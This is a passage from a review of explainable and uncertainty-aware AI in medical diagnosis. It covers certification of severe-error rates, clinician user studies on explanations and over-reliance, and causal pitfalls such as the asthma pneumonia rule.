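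On the same X-ray collection, the two methods performed similarly under ordinary penalties. When severe mistakes were penalized ten times as heavily, Kiyani and colleagues' method became much worse as the permitted share of misses grew, while Wang and Dobriban's stayed stable and made almost none of the worst errors. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses a separate set of likely outcomes for each action, because a patient's recovery, unlike the diagnosis, depends on the treatment.

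### How many severe cases a safety claim needs

Neither coverage nor average loss limits how often a severely ill patient gets a harmful recommendation. A prediction set can contain melanoma and still lead to routine follow-up. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (November 2026), Li and Yu measure this problem as severe-action error, the share of severe cases for which the system selects an action that clinicians had marked as harmful. They extend Wang and Dobriban's method with a penalty for such actions that increases with the predicted probability of a severe disease.

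On chest X-rays, where the harmful action was to do nothing about an abnormal image, the penalty cut severe-action errors from 4.68% to 0.54%. Average loss rose from 0.39 to 1.18 because more patients received unnecessary tests or treatment. Always choosing the safe action would have raised it to 2.94.

An observed error rate of 0.54% does not prove that the true rate is below 1%. Suppose a hospital tests one fixed system on n severe cases and sees no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The hospital therefore needs 299 severe cases without an error to support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If there is one error, it needs 473 cases. If one patient in 100 has the severe disease, finding 299 cases means following about 30,000 patients.

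Li and Yu needed even more cases because they compared many versions of their system, up to 2,394 for the X-rays, and one could look safe by luck. To correct for this, they required stronger evidence for each version. The table shows how many severe cases they had and how many they would have needed if there had been no errors.

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
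|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Retinas of people with diabetes | 65 | 180 | 918 |

Li and Yu could not certify the 1% limit for any of the three. They certified the 5% limit for chest X-rays and for severe skin lesions as a whole, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer. The system made no errors on the 42 squamous cell carcinoma cases, but its true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6% after the correction. Even for a single system tested once, the true error rate could be about 7% after 42 cases without an error. Their software therefore does not make the 5% claim for squamous cell carcinoma, but still makes it for severe skin lesions as a whole.

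The method's sets for skin lesions contained about six of the eight possible diagnoses on average, so they were of little use as lists for a doctor. The results also depend heavily on the loss tables, which five clinicians supplied. When Li and Yu halved the loss assigned to harmful actions on the X-rays, severe-action errors rose to about 3%. Adding referral to a specialist as an option lowered the average loss, but when referral carried the lowest loss, the system referred every patient. All these figures come from old images with known diagnoses, and no patient was treated on the system's advice.

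## How clinicians respond to explanations in experiments

Whether a proof or a coverage guarantee helps a patient depends on what clinicians do after seeing it, and researchers can only learn that by testing people. Their experiments measure whether people like an explanation, whether it increases their trust in the model, whether it makes their diagnoses more accurate, and how often they follow the model's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance).

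Most experiments on rules measure only how much people like and trust them. The experiments on diagnosis mainly use heatmaps, named image features, or written text, so their results may not hold for rules or probabilities.

### Nurses and physicians rate anchors

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation of a neural network that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The network uses 55 inputs, including vital signs and blood tests from several points in the patient's stay. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two US university health systems each assessed five realistic but artificial patients, all with risk scores in the top 5%.

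For every patient, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual explanation and an anchor, in random order. One anchor had four conditions: the patient's lactate was above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission, and about five hours later the patient was receiving extra oxygen, was breathing more than 20 times a minute and had a heart rate above 92. As long as these conditions held, changes to other measurements were unlikely to take the patient out of the high-risk group.

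Participants rated their agreement with three statements from -2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The table shows the averages.

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual explanation | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

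Attributions scored highest on all three, but only by about a fifth of a point. When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Anchors then scored 0.82 for being understandable, and attributions scored 0.85. The attributions also had an advantage in content, because they showed the five most important inputs plus any others that appeared in the anchor or the counterfactual explanation.

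To measure changes in behaviour, Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five findings that they thought best indicated the patient's risk, then let them revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, participants changed 0.81 positions after an attribution, 0.68 after an anchor and 0.54 after a counterfactual explanation. The researchers conclude that explanations can improve decisions by drawing attention to important findings. The experiment shows that explanations influenced participants, but because the rankings had no correct answer, it doesn't show that the influence was for the better.

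Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and 13 of those 18 included rules. Of the 38 who answered a question about the length of rules, 32 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full list. But dropping conditions from an anchor would usually leave its precision below the target.

### Raw rules and a list of factors

People like rules even less when several apply to the same patient. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) studied a new version of the model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. This version has 207 rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each. Participants saw the estimated risk for four patient profiles with one of three explanations: the raw rules that applied to the patient, a radar chart of clinical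 factors, or a list of the same factors with a percentage for each.

| Display | Interpretability (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The 29 participants included AI experts and non-experts, but the researchers collected no other information about them, so the group may have included no clinicians. The experts liked the raw rules no better than the others did, which suggests that unfamiliarity with AI was not the main problem. Unlike the rules, the list combined 79 inputs into 29 clinical factors, weighted them and left out the cut-offs. Any of these changes could account for its higher ratings.

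The preferred display was not based on the most faithful scores. To test faithfulness, Umbrico and colleagues replaced each method's ten highest-ranked inputs, one after another, with values from other patients and measured how far the model's support for its original output fell. The average fall was 0.38 for SHAP, 0.30 for a simple count of how often each input appeared in the patient's rules, 0.26 for the weighted scores behind the list, and 0.04 for inputs in random order. The weighted scores still identified inputs that mattered to the model, but a designer relying on ratings alone would not have noticed that the simple count did so slightly better.

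### Recognising the deciding factor without predicting the system

Self-rated understanding can also be wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested what people actually learned from rules. The participants were Dutch adults without diabetes, not clinicians. They imagined having type 1 diabetes and received a computer's advice on how much insulin to take. One group saw rules, another saw examples of similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation. A typical rule was that the computer advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees.

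In the first experiment, 45 people practised with the system and then faced 30 new situations. They predicted the system's advice in each one and chose the factor that decided it. The group that had seen rules was clearly better at choosing the deciding factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. People without explanations already chose the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

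People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. But across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (-0.007) with how well they predicted its advice. The ratings that Brown and colleagues collected could be an equally unreliable measure of real understanding, a limitation they acknowledge.

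A rule for one case leaves out most of the system's logic, which may be why it helped little with new cases. Someone who knows that the invented pneumonia network outputs "pneumonia" for an opacity and a fever still can't tell what it will output for a patient with a raised marker and a fever. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did predict a model's outputs well from anchors, but they could decline to answer when a rule did not apply.

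The second experiment tested whether explanations helped people choose the right dose. The system gave another 45 participants advice that was wrong in a third of cases, which they could discover from feedback during 18 practice rounds. In the 30 test rounds that followed, both groups with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without them, but neither made significantly more correct decisions.

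The evidence that rules persuade people is weak. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and van der Waa and colleagues note that excluding one person in the rules group, who followed the advice only a third of the time, affected the result. The evidence that examples persuade people is much stronger (p < 0.001).

### How persuasion can raise accuracy

Health workers also give more weight to advice that comes with an explanation. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, ran an online experiment with 28 people, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw a neural network's prediction and made a second estimate. The researchers calculated

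weight of advice = |final estimate - first estimate| / |advice - first estimate|

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they accepted it completely. The advice was always that the patient would have a heart attack, which counted as 100%, so someone who raised their estimate from 40% to about 59% gave it a weight of 0.31. The median weight was 0.31 when the network's prediction came with an explanation and lower when it did not. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had mattered most and named missing ones that would have changed the prediction.

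Panigutti and colleagues deliberately used only patients for whom the network was right, so anyone who moved towards its advice also moved towards the correct answer. The experiment therefore could not show whether the explanation helped people judge the advice or simply made it more persuasive.

An explanation can raise doctors' accuracy without making them better at recognising errors. The invented network outputs "pneumonia" for all 260 patients with an opacity and a fever, and is right about 192 of them. Suppose doctors accept 80% of these outputs, regardless of whether they are right, and conclude "no pneumonia" for the other patients. They would be right about 167 patients (64%). If an explanation persuaded them to accept 90%, again regardless of whether they are right, they would be right about 180 (69%), but would accept 61 wrong outputs instead of 54.

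The same persuasion would do harm if the network were poor. If it were right about only 40% of the patients, accepting 90% of its outputs instead of 80% would reduce the doctors' accuracy from 44% to 42%. A useful experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report separately how often people followed it.

### Heatmaps of a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice, in one of the largest experiments of this kind. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They worked in 13 states, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on the US government's patient safety website AHRQ PSNet.

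The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. They also saw a model's rating for these diagnoses. A random half received heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the rating was based on.

Participants were right about 73% of the time without the model. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not make up for the loss. At these rates, a good model without heatmaps would provide no net benefit if about a fifth of its outputs were biased in this way.

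For patients over 80, the heatmaps could point to the flaw by highlighting areas of low bone density, a sign of age, not pneumonia. A clinician who understood this could have discounted the model's rating. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone may not realize that the model is using the patient's age.

A doctor might find it much easier to reject a rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, the output is pneumonia", because the rule would state the flaw in words. But this experiment tested only heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether rules would reduce over-reliance.

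### Named features in melanoma diagnosis

Explanations in medical terms may be easier to check than heatmaps. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a network that detects features dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. This built-in rule is similar to the N-of-M rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from networks. The display names the features and outlines where they appear.

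The 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases, first on their own, then with the network's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of melanomas correctly identified and the share of harmless moles correctly identified.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
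| Agreement with the network | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Adding the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the network by about 18%, but the 0.9-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The increase in over-reliance was also not significant, though its 95% confidence interval ran from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase, so a substantial increase remains possible.

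The effect of explanations also varied between clinicians. Those who rarely used dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. Accuracy rose the most among clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy. A list of features may help only clinicians who can tell whether those features are present.

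Experts disagree about which features matter. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.28 for two clinicians looking at the same image and 0.27 for a clinician and the network. An explanation that seems sensible to one dermatologist may therefore seem wrong to another. Clinicians tended to trust the network more when its features matched their own, but the correlation was only 0.087.

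A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the network's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

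The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. The new network was more accurate, the display showed only the explanation the network was most confident about, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. In the 2024 version, the features the network named determined its diagnosis. The new network had a separate output for the diagnosis, so the named features apparently no longer determined it. The explanations may therefore have become more helpful to dermatologists but less faithful to the network.

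All the doctors saw the images first without explanations and then with them, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing the images a second time. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. However, a second look could help even a doctor who does not remember the first.

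Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked longer at difficult decisions. When they saw only the diagnosis, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points if they agreed with the network and 19.6 if they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Some of this increase may be because there was more on the screen to look at.

### Displaying the network's confidence

Clinicians often ask to see how certain a model is, but they may not use the information well. Showing a probability helps only if it leads them to check doubtful cases more carefully.

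In the third phase of the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians also saw whether the network's diagnosis was confident or uncertain. Their trust in the diagnosis was practically the same either way, averaging 6.95 for confident diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their confidence in their own diagnosis averaged 7.82 when the network's was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a small but statistically significant difference.

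The display may explain little of even this small difference. In the second phase, when clinicians could not see the network's confidence, they were already 0.07 points more confident about the images on which the network was confident, perhaps because those images were easier. The gap was 0.13 points in the third phase, so the display can have added only about 0.06.

These results concern ratings rather than diagnoses. The confidence display also appeared together with the named features, so clinicians may have concentrated on the features. A fair test would show the same advice with and without a calibrated probability and count how often clinicians rejected it when it was wrong.

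### A single answer, a ranked list and written reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared ways of presenting a language model's advice to 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 published cases with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4, a model several generations old, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

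| Measure | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was right | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists' answer matched GPT-4's when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last row separate cases with medically correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. For the ranked list, the row shows matches with the first diagnosis.

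Only written reasoning gave a statistically significant gain over no AI. It was also significantly better than the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice when a model is wrong. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists given written reasoning matched a wrong answer about 30% of the time, about as often as when they saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

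GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (16 of 20 cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (15 of 20). That one case is 5 percentage points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Radiologists still did better with written reasoning in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But when the researchers kept only cases where the three forms of advice were all right or all wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and written reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

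GPT-4 was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so doctors who accepted all its answers would have outscored those who used their own judgment. The gain in accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that written reasoning improved anyone's judgment.

The result for ranked lists is relevant to prediction sets, which also give doctors several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. That would be dangerous whenever a prediction set omits the true diagnosis. But GPT-4's lists were ranked and came with no coverage guarantee, and the over-reliance figures concern the first diagnosis. The ranking might have misled the radiologists more than the list itself, so an unordered prediction set could have a different effect.

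Written reasoning might help even when it did not determine the model's answer, because a radiologist can reject the diagnosis if the scan does not show what the text describes.

### False explanations of good advice

In Jabbour's experiment, the explanations correctly pointed to a flaw in the model. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues instead gave doctors false explanations for a model's usual recommendations. The model suggests insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its own explanations are attributions that also show how pairs of inputs work together, and the researchers adjusted them to agree with medical guidelines.

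Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses.

| Condition | Average difference from the specialists' dose | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Doctors were significantly more accurate with the full system than with no AI, but adding the explanation to the recommended dose did not bring a significant improvement by itself. Junior doctors, with one to three years of experience, gained the most. Senior doctors became more confident but hardly more accurate.

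In another test with ten cases, He and colleagues randomly shuffled the inputs and their contributions, and an expert checked that the resulting explanations made no medical sense. The doctors did not know about the change. The shuffled explanations helped them less and in some cases did harm, and junior doctors were affected most.

This shows that doctors responded to the content of the explanations, not just to the presence of one. It does not prove that they believed the false explanations, because the study's benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who recognised an explanation as nonsense and became less confident could also have scored lower. With only eight doctors and ten cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

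The experiment also shows a risk of judging advice by its explanation. A doctor who rejects a good dose recommendation because its explanation is absurd has reasoned sensibly but may still harm the patient. An unfaithful explanation can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

### Fifty-one studies of medical imaging

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 of them. They classified two studies as using explanations based on uncertainty and only one as using rules, although their list of individual methods includes a few more uses of rules. Research on clinicians and medical images therefore offers very little evidence about either type of explanation.

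The quality of the evidence is also poor. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and eight as having a low risk. They automatically gave the worst rating to studies with fewer than ten clinicians. They admit this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but one or two unusual participants can easily change the results of such small studies.

The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome directly.

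| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence increased | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinicians found it useful for their work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-reliance fell, or safety otherwise improved | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions reflect the benefit of the AI rather than of the explanation. One study in this group tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The table also counts studies regardless of how large their effects were.

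The results for safety are much less favourable, and only six studies tested it directly. In one, clinicians saw explanations from SHAP and from AraucanaXAI, a rule-like method based on decision trees. They followed the model's advice in 86% of the cases where it had been made wrong on purpose. This is a high rate of over-reliance, but Ud Din and colleagues give no rate for the same advice without explanations, so the figure does not show that the explanations caused it.

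In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians found explanations harder to understand as they became more detailed. The added detail did not change the clinicians' trust, and it lowered their diagnostic accuracy. The reviewers rated this study as having a low risk of bias, so it deserves more weight than most of the studies with positive results.

The two studies in which safety improved tested designs meant to prevent over-reliance. One design made the AI's advice harder to accept without thinking, and the other showed contrasting explanations. Designers of rule displays could try something similar by showing a rule with the strongest evidence against the diagnosis.

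Only one of the eight studies with a low risk of bias tested an AI system during live patient care. It gave 45 emergency physicians a model's predictions with heatmaps. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

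## From a true description of the model to a reason for acting

The 45 emergency physicians who kept their diagnoses after seeing an accurate model's heatmaps may have ignored good advice, or correctly judged that a heatmap gave them no reason to change them. An explanation is actionable if it gives a clinician a sound reason to accept an output, reject it, order another test or treat the patient. Even a perfect description of the model cannot provide that reason without other evidence.

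### Five premises behind one prescription

Suppose the invented network outputs "pneumonia" for a patient with an opacity, a raised marker and no fever. The screen shows a proven rule: "if there is an opacity and a raised marker, the output is pneumonia". A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because of this rule relies on five premises:

1. The rule describes the network truly.
2. The network is reliable for patients like this one.
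3. The patient really has an opacity and a raised marker.
4. These findings are evidence of the disease, not of how hospitals treated earlier patients.
5. Antibiotics will do this patient more good than harm.

| Premise | What a rule offers | What a probability offers | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True description | Certainty if a solver has proved the rule, otherwise an estimate | Nothing | Tests of fidelity and faithfulness |
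| Reliable model | Nothing | Support, if it is calibrated on similar patients | Follow-up records from the same hospital |
| Correct findings | A list of what to check | Nothing | An examination or a repeated test |
| Findings that bear on the disease | A list of what to question | Nothing | Medical knowledge and the history of the records |
| Helpful action | Nothing | A number to compare with the action threshold | Treatment trials and the patient's wishes |

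If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, all five would be true only 59% of the time. Proving the rule would raise this to 66%. The prescription might still be right if one premise were false, but the explanation would no longer justify it.

Rejecting an output takes less evidence than acting on it, because one false premise is enough to defeat the argument for acting. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the output is no longer good evidence of pneumonia, and the doctor can disregard it without knowing anything about the network's weights. The patient may still be ill. The rule helps by showing the doctor which marker to check.

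The probability for this patient is 0.68, well above the action threshold of 0.20. But that threshold came from assumed values for the benefit and harm of treatment, which vary from case to case. Antibiotics do not work against a virus, for example, and a patient near the end of life who wants only comfort might refuse a treatment that another patient with the same probability would accept.

### The asthma rule

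The premise about earlier treatment is easy to overlook, and it did not hold in a well-known project from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with a c-statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

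Another program learned rules from the same kind of records, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger for these patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted such patients at once, often directly to intensive care. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. Together, these factors brought their death rate below that of other patients.

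The rule therefore described both the model and the records correctly, and doctors could easily check whether a patient had asthma. But the plan to use the model to help decide who needed hospital treatment was dangerous, since patients with asthma had survived because they received intensive treatment.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive prompt intensive care, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk for these patients, and its predictions would match new records as long as doctors kept giving them intensive care. But if doctors sent 1,000 of them home because of this prediction, 200 would die instead of 50.

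Caruana points out that the same model could suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. But doctors deciding whom to admit need to know what would happen without that care. Anyone reporting a probability of death therefore has to say what treatment it assumes.

### How a readable rule exposed the problem

Nobody could interpret the neural networks, but the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

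Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each finding and terms for ten pairs of findings. Its c-statistic was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care.

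The rule-learning program had not revealed the pattern for chest pain. Readable rules can expose a dangerous pattern only if one of them contains it, so a short rule set may leave others hidden.

Other curves reflected how hospitals recorded their data. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys remove) had not been measured appeared to be at lower risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. The records listed heart rate as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because zero stood for any normal value. A doctor would need to know this to understand a rule that included "heart rate 0".

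An expert can remove a misleading curve from the model or redraw it. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. One likely reason is that a retrained model could pick up the same pattern from related findings, such as wheezing. Redrawing the curve avoids this, but the new risk estimate comes from the expert's judgment rather than the data.

The doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They might have missed an equally misleading rule that agreed with their expectations. In the newer model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the earlier jump may reflect changes in health insurance or activity after retirement. The later jump may have arisen because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the data. Doctors expect risk to rise with age,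 so few would question a rule with a cut-off at 86, even if less treatment had caused the extra deaths.

### A lower heart rate is not a treatment

Counterfactual explanations can lead to a similar mistake about causes. Suppose an alarm warns of internal bleeding after surgery, and the explanation is that the alarm would stop if the patient's heart rate were lower. This could be true of the model, but it does not follow that the doctor should slow the patient's heart.

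Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are bleeding. A fast heart rate is present in 160 of the patients who are bleeding and 80 of those who are not. The alarm sounds for all 240. Of the 760 patients with a slower heart rate, 40 are bleeding, or about 5%. Now suppose a doctor gives all 240 patients with an alarm a drug that slows the heart. The two relevant probabilities are

P(bleeding, given a slower heart rate) = 40/760 = 5%

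P(bleeding, given that a doctor slowed a fast heart rate) = 160/240 = 67%

The model learned the 5% from patients whose hearts were slower without the drug. It would give the treated patients the same 5% and the alarm would stop, but 160 of them would still be bleeding. The drug could also make them worse, because a faster heartbeat helps to keep blood moving when some has been lost. The counterfactual explanation could be the same for a patient whose illness is an abnormal heart rhythm, for whom slowing the heart might be the right treatment.

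König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between changing a model's prediction and changing the condition it predicts. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor could take cough drops, which would reduce the symptoms and might change the prediction but would not affect the infection. Their alternative looks for the least costly action a for which

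P(the real condition improves, given that the person does a, and given the person's data before a)

reaches a chosen level. Calculating this requires knowledge of which variables cause which. The method can then limit its search to causes of the condition, which would exclude cough drops but allow vaccination. König and colleagues tested it on artificial and partly artificial data and found that it led to real improvement when the causal knowledge was correct. In medicine, that knowledge is often the hardest part to obtain.

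König and colleagues also argue that a counterfactual explanation must be true to the model if someone wants to contest an output, but true to the world if they want advice. The heart rate explanation could therefore help someone contest the alarm. If a sensor had slipped and recorded the wrong heart rate, the explanation would show that the error affected the model's output.

Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between describing a model and giving a reason to act. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) presents a method for generating counterfactual explanations. Users can stop the method from changing fixed characteristics such as age and sex. The paper opens with the question of whether a person who had never smoked would have lung cancer, but it leaves out causal models because they are difficult to build. The method can find values close to the patient's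 that the model classifies as healthy. These values are not a treatment plan, because the method does not establish that a treatment could produce them or that producing them would cure anyone.

Attributions lead to the same kind of error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published papers, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Standard attributions do not support this, and interpreting them as real-world causes requires a separate causal model. In the *Explanation Navigator* (2026) study, four participants took an input's current contribution as a sign of which way to change it. Four also made the reverse mistake, concluding from a counterfactual explanation that an input had counted against the original result.

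A counterfactual explanation may not show how the model would respond to a slightly different change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would change the decision. With a complex model, the applicant can't safely assume that the new decision would hold if their income were higher still, or if they were two years older. Similarly, an alarm might stop at a heart rate of 95 but sound again at 85, or at 95 the next day when other measurements had changed.

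*From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) suggests combining counterfactual explanations with causal knowledge so that people receive only changes they can act on. For the bleeding alarm, such a system would leave out changes to heart rate and might suggest looking for the source of the bleeding. That advice would come from medical knowledge, which the network's weights do not contain.

### The case for validation

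Some researchers conclude that hospitals should rely on evidence that a model works rather than on explanations of its individual outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works. They object that these explanations only approximate the model, can change greatly when the input changes slightly, and may make doctors overconfident. They do not extend this criticism to models that people can read directly.

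They propose instead to test how well a system performs in the hands of its intended users, with clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They compare such systems to medicines. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because regulators and other experts have examined it.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour validation over explanations for individual decisions. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which discusses their work, concludes that current post hoc methods cannot give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient. A more recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), supports some of these complaints, finding that post hoc explanations are often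 unstable, describe the model imperfectly and have had too little clinical testing.

The objection that explanations are only approximate does not apply to a rule proven to hold for the model. But even such a rule is no evidence that the model's diagnoses are reliable, which is the strongest argument for validating the model.

The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation, since doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. *"Just" accuracy?* replies that patients are owed reasons when a system helps to distribute scarce resources. Babic and colleagues agree. If a model decided who received one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer a readable model even if it were less accurate.

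The comparison with medicines also holds only if the trials exist. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices in the United States reached the market because their manufacturers showed that they were similar to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. By Lunde's count, almost none of the cleared devices had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, so doctors still cannot rely on such evidence.

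### The case for explanation

Amann and colleagues reply that even a well-validated model makes errors, and that doctors who disagree with the model need some way to decide whether to follow it. They expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, which affect a whole group of patients, and much less with random ones.

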